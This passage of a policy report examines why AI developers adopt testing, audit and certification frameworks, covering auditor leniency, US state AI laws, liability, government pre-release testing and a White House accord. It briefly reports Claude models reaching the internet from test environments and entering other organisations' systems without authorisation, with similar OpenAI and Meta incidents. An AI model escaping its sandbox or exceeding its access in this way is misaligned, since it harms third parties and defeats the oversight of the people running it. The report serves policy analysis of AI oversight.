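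Car emissions tests provide good evidence that competition makes inspectors lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities in New York State. Facilities with more competitors nearby were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. These inspectors applied a legal standard under government licence, so AI certifiers with a looser standard and no government supervision could easily be even more lenient.

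BSI reports that firms are racing to advertise AI audits, which could create a "wild west" of unaccredited providers. BSI sells accredited certification, so it would benefit if buyers worried about this, but the emissions study suggests that buyers should worry. The usual remedy is accreditation, in which another body checks the certifiers. For this purpose, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001. Accreditation should remove the worst certifiers, but a seller can still choose the most lenient of those that remain.

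Under AIUC-1, a seller can't shop for an easier tester, because AIUC runs the technical tests and issues the certificates itself, while auditors collect the evidence. But AIUC also writes the standard, accredits the auditors and earns more if more companies pass, which gives it a conflict of interest. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own products.

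AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business gives it a reason to be strict. Suppose AIUC earns $20,000 from certifying an unsafe agent that has a 2% chance of causing a $5 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000, so AIUC would be foolish to certify the agent. This argument is good for agents that AIUC insures, to the extent that AIUC pays the claims itself. If another insurer pays them, or the seller buys no insurance, AIUC keeps the $20,000 and risks only its reputation.

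The most direct solution is to stop sellers from choosing their auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and sometimes checked their work with a second visit. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a pollution reading was within the limit, and the plants then polluted less.

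The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a federal clearinghouse that would assign AI auditors in a similar way. Large buyers could get part of the benefit sooner by naming the auditor in their contracts, paying for the audit themselves and asking sellers to disclose every failed attempt.

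## Adoption because of liability and expected regulation

Buyers and insurers mostly care about harm that costs them money. If an AI system injures someone outside the contract, that person may sue, or a state attorney general may act. A company that fears either has a reason to adopt a framework that no law requires, because an optional text can gain legal force in four ways:

- **Safe harbour.** A law protects companies that follow the text, often through a defence they have to prove.
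- **Duty to disclose.** A law makes companies state publicly whether or how they follow the text.
- **Standard of care.** A court treats the text as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done.
- **False claims.** A company that claims to follow the text, but doesn't, is liable for deceiving people.

Five US states have passed AI laws that refer to outside standards, though Colorado has since replaced its law.

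| Law | Status in December 2026 | Outside standards | What follows for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, HB 149 | In force | NIST's generative AI profile, or another recognised framework | Part of a defence against state penalties |
| California, SB 53 | In force | National and international standards and industry best practices, none by name | Large developers must publish how they approach them |
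| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | The same categories as California | Large developers must publish "in detail" how they handle them |
| Montana, section 2-10-205 | In force | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Deployers of AI that controls critical infrastructure must consider it |
| Colorado, SB 24-205 | Replaced before it took effect | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 and equivalents | None |

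None of these laws names a particular benchmark. A company that adopts a framework because of them will mostly produce policies and records, and will still have to choose its own tests.

### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage people to harm themselves. Individuals can't sue under it, but the attorney general can seek up to $200,000 for each violation that the company can't cure.

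A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing (including red-teaming), following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only the internal review defence requires the company to substantially comply with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile, a guide to managing the risks of generative AI, or with another recognised framework.

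The Texas law gives a company an affirmative defence if it discovers a violation in one of four ways, only one of which also requires compliance with NIST's framework or a similar one. Compliance alone isn't enough. Some summaries describe the defence more broadly. Fryc, in *Incentives or Obligations?*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, describes it as available to companies that comply with such a framework. The attorney general also has to give a company 60 days' notice, and can't sue if the company fixes the violation in that time and documents the fix. Most companies would probably rely on that provision first.

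Colorado's original act, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), would have given outside standards a much larger role. It would have required most organisations that used AI to help make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them, to have a programme for managing the risk of discrimination. The programme would have had to be reasonable in light of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent.

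The act also offered a defence, but its terms were stricter than those in Texas. The company had to discover and cure the violation, and otherwise comply with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. It had to prove all of this, and it could use the defence only in actions brought by the attorney general.

No company used that defence, because the act never took effect. Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on April 27, 2026, about two months before it was due to start. On May 14 the governor signed a replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies from January 2027. Companies will have to tell people when automated technology influences an important decision, explain unfavourable outcomes within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable.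 The new act doesn't mention NIST or ISO, and complying with it is no defence under other laws. A company that got an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mainly for the Colorado defence never received that protection, although the certificate may still help it win customers.

### What a defence is worth

Suppose a company has a 2% chance of losing a $50 million judgment, an expected loss of $1 million. A defence that halves the expected loss saves $500,000, which justifies a $300,000 testing programme. If courts accept the defence only half the time, the programme saves $250,000 and the company is $50,000 worse off. The company breaks even if courts accept the defence 60% of the time.

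Nobody knows how often courts will accept a new defence until they have decided some cases, and a phrase like "substantially complies" makes it harder to guess. A specific framework helps because it is much easier for a company to prove that it kept a fifth of the questions aside for the final run than to prove that its testing was appropriate.

Only the programme's extra cost matters in this calculation. If the company already spends $200,000 on the same tests to satisfy its customers, the expected savings from the defence need to cover only the remaining $100,000, and an acceptance rate of 20% is enough. Liability and buyers' demands can therefore together lead a company to adopt the programme when neither would alone.

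The Texas defence is worth far less than the one in this example because it doesn't apply to private lawsuits. Five violations at the maximum of $200,000 each would cost a company $1 million. If the chance of that is 2%, even a perfect defence saves only $20,000 on average. Penalties for continuing violations, of up to $40,000 a day, could raise the figure, but the defence would still rarely cover the cost of a testing programme by itself.

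A defence against private claims would be a much stronger incentive. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a company whose cybersecurity programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against tort claims over a data breach. Fryc lists bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont that would do something similar for AI and product liability. Developers would have to test and audit their systems in line with "industry best practices" and give the attorney general a data sheet that includes their red-teaming results.

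Under such a law, an injured person might get nothing from a company that followed a weak framework. Most of these frameworks set no pass mark, so a developer could run every recommended test, get alarming results, release the model and still claim the defence. Unless the legislature decides what results are acceptable, that decision is left to the company. NTIA argued in 2024 that separate legal requirements are needed to set norms, because standards bodies hesitate to settle questions of policy and values.

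### Publishing a framework and having to follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from such models that describes its approach to ten topics, including outside standards, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the use of third-party evaluators. These duties do not cover models trained with less computation, however capable they are.

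The law requires developers to describe how they approach outside standards, but not to follow any. A developer could apparently comply by writing that it incorporates none of them, but customers and journalists would be able to read that statement.

California penalises a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue. Suppose a developer's framework promises an external evaluation before every major release, and the developer skips one to meet a deadline. The developer can be liable for a civil penalty even though the law didn't require external evaluations. This makes the promises in a framework much closer to a legal duty than an ordinary public pledge is.

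New York will have nearly the same rule. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, so New York can add detail without passing another law. The governor signed the final version on March 27 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

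The California law's penalties are small for the developers it covers. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any such developer's revenue, whereas the EU can fine up to 3%. A developer might worry more about a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise than about the fine.

Enforceable promises also give developers a reason to keep their frameworks vague. One developer's framework might promise five attempts at every task and 20 days' access for outside evaluators, while another's promises "appropriate" testing. If both developers make three attempts and give evaluators ten days, only the first has clearly broken its promise. New York's requirement to describe things "in detail" discourages vagueness but doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

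A developer can also change its framework, though both states require it to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. This makes it harder to drop a commitment quietly, but a developer that expects to miss a commitment can still remove it first.

California's law also lets the state's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or "guidance document" as an alternative to the state's own rules for reporting serious safety incidents. A developer that declares it will follow the alternative complies with the state's reporting rules as far as it meets the alternative's requirements, and violates state law if it doesn't. Nonbinding federal guidance would thus become binding on a company that made this declaration. New York's law has a similar provision. Both provisions cover only incident reporting, but a legislature could treat guidance on model testing the same way.

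Montana's law does not fit neatly into any of the four routes. Under the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), a company that uses AI to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers" the latest version of NIST's framework, which it can do without following the framework. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* explains that the original bill also required companies to be able to switch off the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed this shutdown requirement but kept the one for a policy.

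The words "latest version", which Colorado's original act also used, give NIST some unusual power. When it revises its framework, companies in Montana have a new version to consider, even though no Montana legislator has voted on it.

### Voluntary standards in court

In a negligence case, the injured person has to show that the defendant took less care than a reasonable person or company would have. Voluntary standards can help show what reasonable care is. In *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), a girl broke her leg on playground equipment at a South Carolina school. The trial judge excluded national playground safety guidelines, which the school had no legal duty to follow, but the appeals court held that the jury should have heard about them. By the same reasoning, a court could admit NIST's guidance in a case about an AI system.

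A developer can use this kind of evidence to show which tests it ran, and a plaintiff can use it to show that the developer skipped a well-known test, but neither settles the case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboats unseaworthy because they had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though most tugs at the time didn't carry radios as standard equipment. A company can therefore follow its industry's usual testing practices and still be negligent if the whole industry tests too little.

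Fryc makes the much stronger claim that judges already rely on documents such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework when they decide what reasonable care is. But the article names no AI case in which a court relied on a voluntary standard. The cases it cites on the standard of care, *Elledge* and a 2012 decision about a cruise line, predate NIST's framework, which was published in 2023. The article also cites a recent case about an AI chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but as an example of plaintiffs suing over defective products.

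The older cases show that courts could use AI frameworks this way, and a company's lawyers have to decide what to recommend before a court rules. A plausible risk of a large judgment may be enough to make a company adopt a framework. But it is uncertain whether courts will use the frameworks this way, and a company that treats it as settled law will overestimate what the framework protects it from.

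The protection also varies by state. Under strict liability, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. Most states let juries hear about industry standards in such cases, according to Fryc, but some don't. In *Sullivan v. Werner Co.* (2021), a Pennsylvania court upheld a decision to keep a scaffold maker's compliance with industry standards from the jury. An AI developer in the same position could be unable to use even excellent test records in its defense.

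Testing can even make a developer's legal position worse. Courts sometimes award punitive damages, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. Fryc's examples include a manufacturer that followed industry standards but knew about a remaining danger and neither fixed it nor warned customers. A developer that finds a danger in its own tests and releases the model unchanged has created evidence that a plaintiff can use against it, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that it is safer not to test.

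The Texas defence reduces this problem because it protects companies that discover their own violations, as Colorado's would have done. Encouraging companies to look for violations may be a better reason for such defences than rewarding them for following a framework. But the Texas defence applies only to actions by the state, so a developer worried about private lawsuits still has some reason not to look closely for violations.

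Fryc concludes more broadly that voluntary standards are becoming "de facto legal requirements". The state laws partly support this. The California Legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the practice of publishing frameworks, and then made it compulsory for the largest ones. But none of the state laws in force requires a company to follow NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. Colorado came closest, but it removed its references to them. So far, states have mostly required developers to have a framework and let them decide what it contains.

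### Liability for false claims

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, including about whether they follow voluntary standards. For example, joining Privacy Shield, a former arrangement for transferring personal data from the EU to the United States, was voluntary, but the FTC brought cases against dozens of companies that falsely claimed to take part in it or in related programmes.

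The same power covers claims about AI tests. In 2025 the FTC accused Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, of advertising 98% accuracy when independent testing had found 53% on general-purpose content. No law had required Workado to publish an accuracy figure. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents and safeguards, which would help it compare the companies' public statements with their practices. The subpoenas don't mean that the FTC has found a violation.

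California and New York also prohibit large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk or whether they comply with their own frameworks. Both states exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

Liability for false claims mainly affects companies that want to cite a framework without running its tests, and a more specific framework increases their risk. A regulator will struggle to disprove a company's claim that its work is "informed by" NIST guidance, but can use the company's logs to check a claim that it made five attempts at each of 500 tasks. Companies may respond by testing more or by disclosing less. A law that punishes false statements therefore works better alongside a duty to disclose, which stops companies from avoiding liability by saying nothing.

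### Adopting a framework to head off regulation

Companies sometimes adopt voluntary rules hoping that legislators will decide a law is unnecessary. Suppose a proposed law would cost each of five companies $10 million and has a 50% chance of passing. If all five adopt a voluntary framework at a cost of $2 million each, the chance falls to 20%. This reduces the law's expected cost to each company by $3 million, which is more than the framework costs, so the framework is worth adopting.

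However, every company benefits from a lower chance of regulation, even one that does nothing. If one company drops out and the chance rises only to 26%, it loses an expected $600,000 but saves $2 million. Each company would therefore prefer the other four to do the work. Such free riding is easier to prevent in an industry with a few large developers, where everyone can see who has dropped out.

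The calculation also depends on how likely the law is to pass. If political changes lower that chance to 10%, a framework that cuts it to 4% saves each company an expected $600,000 but still costs $2 million, so even companies that cooperated perfectly would stop.

Companies in other industries also appear to act voluntarily when they expect regulation. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) studied toxic chemical releases in US states and used membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies reduced their releases more where membership was higher. Conservation-minded states may also have more demanding customers and employees, so the threat may not explain the whole difference.

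The motive is harder to establish for AI. The White House commitments of 2023 were meant to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force, so the companies that signed them expected regulation. Most of the large developers also signed the EU's Code of Practice shortly before their duties under the AI Act began. The law had already passed by then, so they were preparing for regulation they could no longer prevent.

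A company can also adopt a framework to shape the law that follows. California's law requires much the same kind of document that Anthropic first published two years earlier, and Anthropic supported the bill, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. A developer that already has a framework needs to do little more to comply with such a law, while a rival without one has to develop one. But a developer that thought the law was needed would also have supported it, so Anthropic's support doesn't reveal its motive.

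Both frontier laws also became milder before they were final. California cut its maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Company frameworks may have made legislators more comfortable with lower penalties, but legislators soften bills for many reasons.

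In 2026 the threat from some AI laws weakened. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects Colorado's decision to repeal and replace its AI act to wider worries about overregulation, which also appeared in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay parts of its AI Act. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* adds that technology companies had warned the original Colorado act would drive business out of the state. Companies that successfully opposed the act have less reason to follow the standards it mentioned, unless someone else asks them to.

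Companies can abandon voluntary commitments when regulation seems less likely. In 2000, while US officials were considering privacy legislation, a group of online advertising companies agreed on privacy principles through the Network Advertising Initiative. *Many Failures* (Gellman and Dixon, 2011) describes how the initiative's membership fell from 12 companies to two within a few years, as the threat of legislation receded, and grew again when regulators' interest returned. Many internet companies also collapsed in those years, which probably explains some of the fall.

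Video game ratings lasted longer. After US Senate hearings on violent games in 1993, senators threatened to create a federal ratings body, and the industry set up its own board the following year. The threat passed, but by then large shops and console makers wanted ratings on the games they handled, so publishers kept submitting games for rating. Companies could likewise keep adopting ISO/IEC 42001 after its removal from Colorado law if enough buyers ask for the certificate.

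## Adoption through agreements with governments

Governments can also get companies to accept tests by offering something in return. Five large US developers have agreed to let the government examine their models before release, although no law requires them to.

### What each side gains

A government can test for things that a developer isn't allowed to know about. Intelligence agencies keep secret much of what they learn about foreign hackers' methods and unrepaired weaknesses in important software. A developer's staff can try a model on published hacking exercises, but they can't check whether it would reinvent a technique they have never heard of. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes agreements under which CAISI can test models in classified environments, with evaluators from other agencies taking part. If the tests find a dangerous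 ability, the developer gets an early warning, although officials may be able to share only the conclusion.

The government gets access to closed models before the public does, and developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards. These versions are often more revealing because refusals in the ordinary version can hide much of what a model can do. If a model could break into 60% of test systems but refused 95 of every 100 requests to try, a tester would record a success rate of about 3%. A criminal who found a way around the refusals could still break into 60%. Early access also gives officials time to help banks, hospitals and utilities prepare.

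Developers may also want the government's goodwill. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, the Skadden lawyers Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note that the executive order President Trump signed in June 2026 has no penalties for companies that stay out. But they think those companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or getting federal cybersecurity resources early. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations expects US developers to take part, if only to forestall more invasive regulation (summarised in PPC Land, 2026). These are outsiders' predictions, so they are weak evidence of what motivates the companies.

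Goodwill from testing doesn't seem to protect a company in other disputes. Anthropic signed a testing agreement in 2024, but in February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic had refused to drop its bans on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. A federal court blocked the designation a month later.

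### From two agreements to five

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. NIST refers to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's AI Action Plan, but doesn't say which terms changed. Both companies remained in the agreements. They may have valued the tests or thought it unwise to turn down a new administration.

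On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models.

That number shows that companies had gone beyond endorsing government tests and accepted outside checks, but it is much weaker evidence of how thorough those checks were. Forty evaluations could mean 40 models tested once or ten models tested four times, and the agreements cover tests both before and after release. NIST credits the agreements with "driving voluntary product improvements" but gives no example, so the public can't tell whether a result ever delayed a release.

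A company that signs one of these agreements accepts a tester without knowing exactly which tests the tester will run. NIST says it drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests unreleased models on a voluntary basis, and Levi and colleagues consider its role more firmly established than its US counterparts' roles.

### The executive order of June 2026

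On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that required developers of powerful AI systems to share safety test results with the government. Sixteen months later, he signed a narrower, voluntary version of the same idea.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was a large part of the reason. In April 2026 the company limited access to the model because it was so good at finding weaknesses in widely used software. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell then called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street firms to warn them about it, according to O'Brien's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026).

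The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with roughly these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The government assesses the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmarking process. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether the model is above the threshold.
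3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

The threshold determines which models the government would like to see early. Exceeding it doesn't count as a failure, and the order gives nobody the power to block a release because of the results.

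The order counts the 30 days back from the model's release to trusted partners, although O'Brien and others describe them as a period before public release. It sets no limit on how long trusted partners can have exclusive access, so a developer that follows the whole process could wait much longer than a month before selling the model to everyone else.

The order states that this section does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House added on social media that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models". The order's wording limits what officials can do under it, but Congress or a later president could still make the tests compulsory. Levi and colleagues think the framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

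Under another clause, the order creates no rights enforceable in court against the government. If agencies kept a model for 45 days, the developer couldn't sue over the 30-day limit based on the order alone, though it might have a separate contract. The developer's main protection is that it can refuse to hand over its next model.

Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the criteria for choosing models and partners were vague. He worried that the government could "weaponize" the NSA director's discretion against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. An exact threshold would reduce this danger but is hard to write. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations points out, in an analysis summarised by PPC Land, that a model that looks unremarkable on its own could become a powerful hacking tool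 as part of an automated system. A narrow definition would miss such models, while a broad one would cover more models than the few qualified people could test.

### The earlier draft and its 90 days

Trump had planned to sign the order on May 21 but cancelled hours before the signing. Politico published the draft the next day. The draft gave the government up to 90 days of early access, while some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR adds that Trump reportedly cancelled after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

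How long a government has access to a model before release can matter a great deal to the developer. If a company expects its new model to stay ahead of rivals for 120 days, a 90-day wait uses up three quarters of that lead, a 30-day wait a quarter, and a 14-day wait about an eighth. The company probably loses less time than this, because the government can test the model while the company finishes its own checks.

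The final order shortened the draft's 90-day window to about 30 days, closer to the 14 days that some in the industry wanted. Little else changed, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the two texts nearly identical. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, described the shorter window as a "minor win" for the industry.

Industry pressure is the most likely explanation for the shorter window, though the evidence is circumstantial. Some of the industry had apparently accepted the earlier version, since several AI companies had planned to send executives to the ceremony in May. The pressure affected only how long the government could have a model to itself; the classified tests and the NSA director's role stayed in.

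### A framework that outsiders can't read

On August 3 the White House said it had finalised the framework. It didn't release the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using the framework (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). According to Stanciuc, an official told reporters that the work was complete by its deadline and that talks on next steps were under way.

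The tests may well be very exact, because agencies can't compare a model with a threshold until someone has chosen the tasks, the scoring and the cut-off. But most reasons for companies to adopt a voluntary framework depend on other people being able to read it. If the tests are secret, a hospital can't write them into a contract, a court can't easily use them to decide what reasonable care would have been, and a small developer can't run them to find out whether its model is near the threshold.

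Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* suggests that the benchmarks may inform future procurement standards. That could happen in federal purchasing, where the buyer can read the benchmarks. Private buyers could at most ask whether a developer took part, which is of little use if they don't know what the tests measure or how the model performed.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers often discover that a public benchmark has wrong answers or that models can pass it by cheating, but only people with the right clearance can look for such flaws in a secret one.

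The order gives no reason for secrecy, but there is still a good case for keeping some of the framework secret. Developers could train a model on published questions, a problem AILuminate also faces. Publishing a hacking task based on a real, unrepaired weakness would show attackers where to look. If the threshold were published, a developer could avoid scrutiny by adjusting its model to score just below it.

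These reasons apply to the tasks and perhaps to the threshold. They don't explain why the public can't know who sees the results, how the government chooses trusted partners or how a developer can contest a decision. The order called for a classified benchmarking process, but not for secrecy in the voluntary framework around it.

On September 9, 28 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework, in a letter from ARI (2026) (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) and others. They ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the conservative Americans for Prosperity. The letter accepts that there may be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but says the government must disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It makes three main arguments:

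- The public can't hold the government accountable for a process it can't see.
- If only the largest AI companies know the rules, smaller and open-source developers are at a disadvantage.
- Congress needs the framework in order to write its own rules for frontier models.

The second argument seems especially strong. A large developer already in talks with the government can plan a release around the tests, whereas a small one may learn that its model is above the threshold only after announcing a date. The signatories' claim that the framework carries a power to deny the public access to models is less convincing, since the order rules out licensing. However, they can't check whether the framework stays within the order, which rather supports their request.

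The government could meet most of the letter's demands by publishing the procedure and a few tasks it no longer uses, while keeping the current tasks and the threshold secret.

### The White House Accord

The next voluntary agreement was public, but it was very vague. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is one page long plus a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

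1. **Internal controls** to monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The risks include cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and companies should also make sure that their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team** that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. **An independent external auditor or evaluator** that also assesses whether the controls work.
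4. **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The Accord mentions hacking because Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. But the Accord specifies no test that would show whether a model is likely to do this again. It is far less specific than the EU Code on almost every question except who should receive the auditor's report.

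The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, according to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*. This is poor evidence that the two companies object to testing, because both had signed the EU Code and Microsoft had signed an agreement with CAISI in May.

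Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea for the pledge to a conversation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had at a state dinner the week before. Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the lunch, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support for it. Meta had refused to sign the detailed EU Code, and Zuckerberg then drafted a short text with no penalties. One would expect this from a company that wants to limit its obligations, but Meta may have had other objections to the Code, and one case doesn't establish a pattern.

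The Accord is legally only a public pledge, though Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing, or had promised to do, some of what they pledged in the Accord. They also quote Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

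The signatories also disagreed about what they had signed up to. The text says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads this as declaring the job done. A vague text makes it easier for companies that want more regulation and companies that want less to sign the same agreement.

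### How the Accord got its deadlines

The Accord originally had no dates, but it soon had officials responsible for following it up. In early October Trump named four people to lead the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. It set up a working group on the Accord and commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers. No new laws or rules were discussed at the first meeting, but the leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

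On December 3, a little over nine weeks after the signing, the White House published deadlines that the task force had agreed with the six companies. The table compares these deadlines with the four layers, using the dates in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Layer | Commitment of December 3 | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by December 31; have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 | Which tests to run, and what result should stop a release |
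| Internal team | Form it by December 31 | What skills and powers the team needs |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31 | Who qualifies, what criteria the auditor applies, and when the audit must be finished |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 | What counts as fixing a problem |

The Accord thus became much more specific about timing but no more binding. The companies could agree to this fairly easily, because forming a team or hiring an auditor takes a decision and some money. Agreeing on what result should stop a release would be much harder, since a company might then have to hold back a model it had spent heavily on.

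The dates still have some value because anyone will be able to ask each company on January 1 who its auditor is. Under the original text, nobody could have said when a company was late. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside assessors and may be able to meet the deadline by naming one of them. A company without an assessor had four weeks to find an auditor, with no agreed criteria for the work. All the companies can choose an auditor that is easy to satisfy.

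Testing criteria could still follow, because the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The companies have some reason to show progress, because officials will know which of them met their deadlines when deciding what to do next. The task force's 120 days end on February 12, 2027, twelve days after the last deadline. But if officials look only at the dates, a company that hires an auditor on December 31 will count as having kept its promise, even if the auditor checks very little.

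## Adoption because other companies report the same tests

Developers announcing new models mostly report the same few tests, although neither the White House Accord nor the state laws that refer to outside standards name any benchmarks. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a paper on a new software engineering benchmark, reviewed 39 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from the year ending October 21, 2026, and found 26 public coding benchmarks. All six developers used Terminal-Bench, which appeared in 34 of the releases, while eight of the other benchmarks appeared in only one release each.

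A test score means little if nobody else uses the test. If a developer reports 62% on its own benchmark, customers can't tell whether that is good. But if five rivals have scored between 40% and 55% on the same benchmark, the developer can advertise that it scored higher. Economists call this a network effect, in which each user of something gains when other people use it too, as with telephones.

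### How a worse test can persist

Suppose a company has to choose between two tests. Test A is better, so it is worth 5 even if nobody else uses it, while test B is worth 3. Each test is worth up to 10 more, in proportion to the share of the company's peers that use it. If a share *p* of peers uses A and the rest use B, then A is worth 5 + 10*p* and B is worth 3 + 10(1 − *p*). A is worth more than B only if *p* is above 40%.

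| Peers using A | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 13 |
| 30% | 8 | 10 |
| 40% | 9 | 9 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 |
| 100% | 15 | 3 |

If 30% of its peers use A, the company chooses B. Other companies make the same calculation, so companies leave A until all of them use B and each gets a payoff of 13. Each would get 15 if they all used A, but a company that switches alone gets only 5, so B can persist just because it came first.

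Companies can get out of this only if enough of them switch to A together to bring its share above 40%. An industry consortium could organise that, or a large customer could ask all its suppliers for A. Companies can also report both tests for a while, which costs more but keeps the old comparisons.

Companies can also move away from a common test when it saturates, meaning that the best models all score about the same. Most of B's value comes from comparing scores, and saturation makes those comparisons much less useful. If full use by peers adds less than 2 to B's value instead of 10, a company gains by switching to A even if nobody follows. The example suggests that a common test can stay in use for a long time despite known flaws, but not once the best models are nearly tied.

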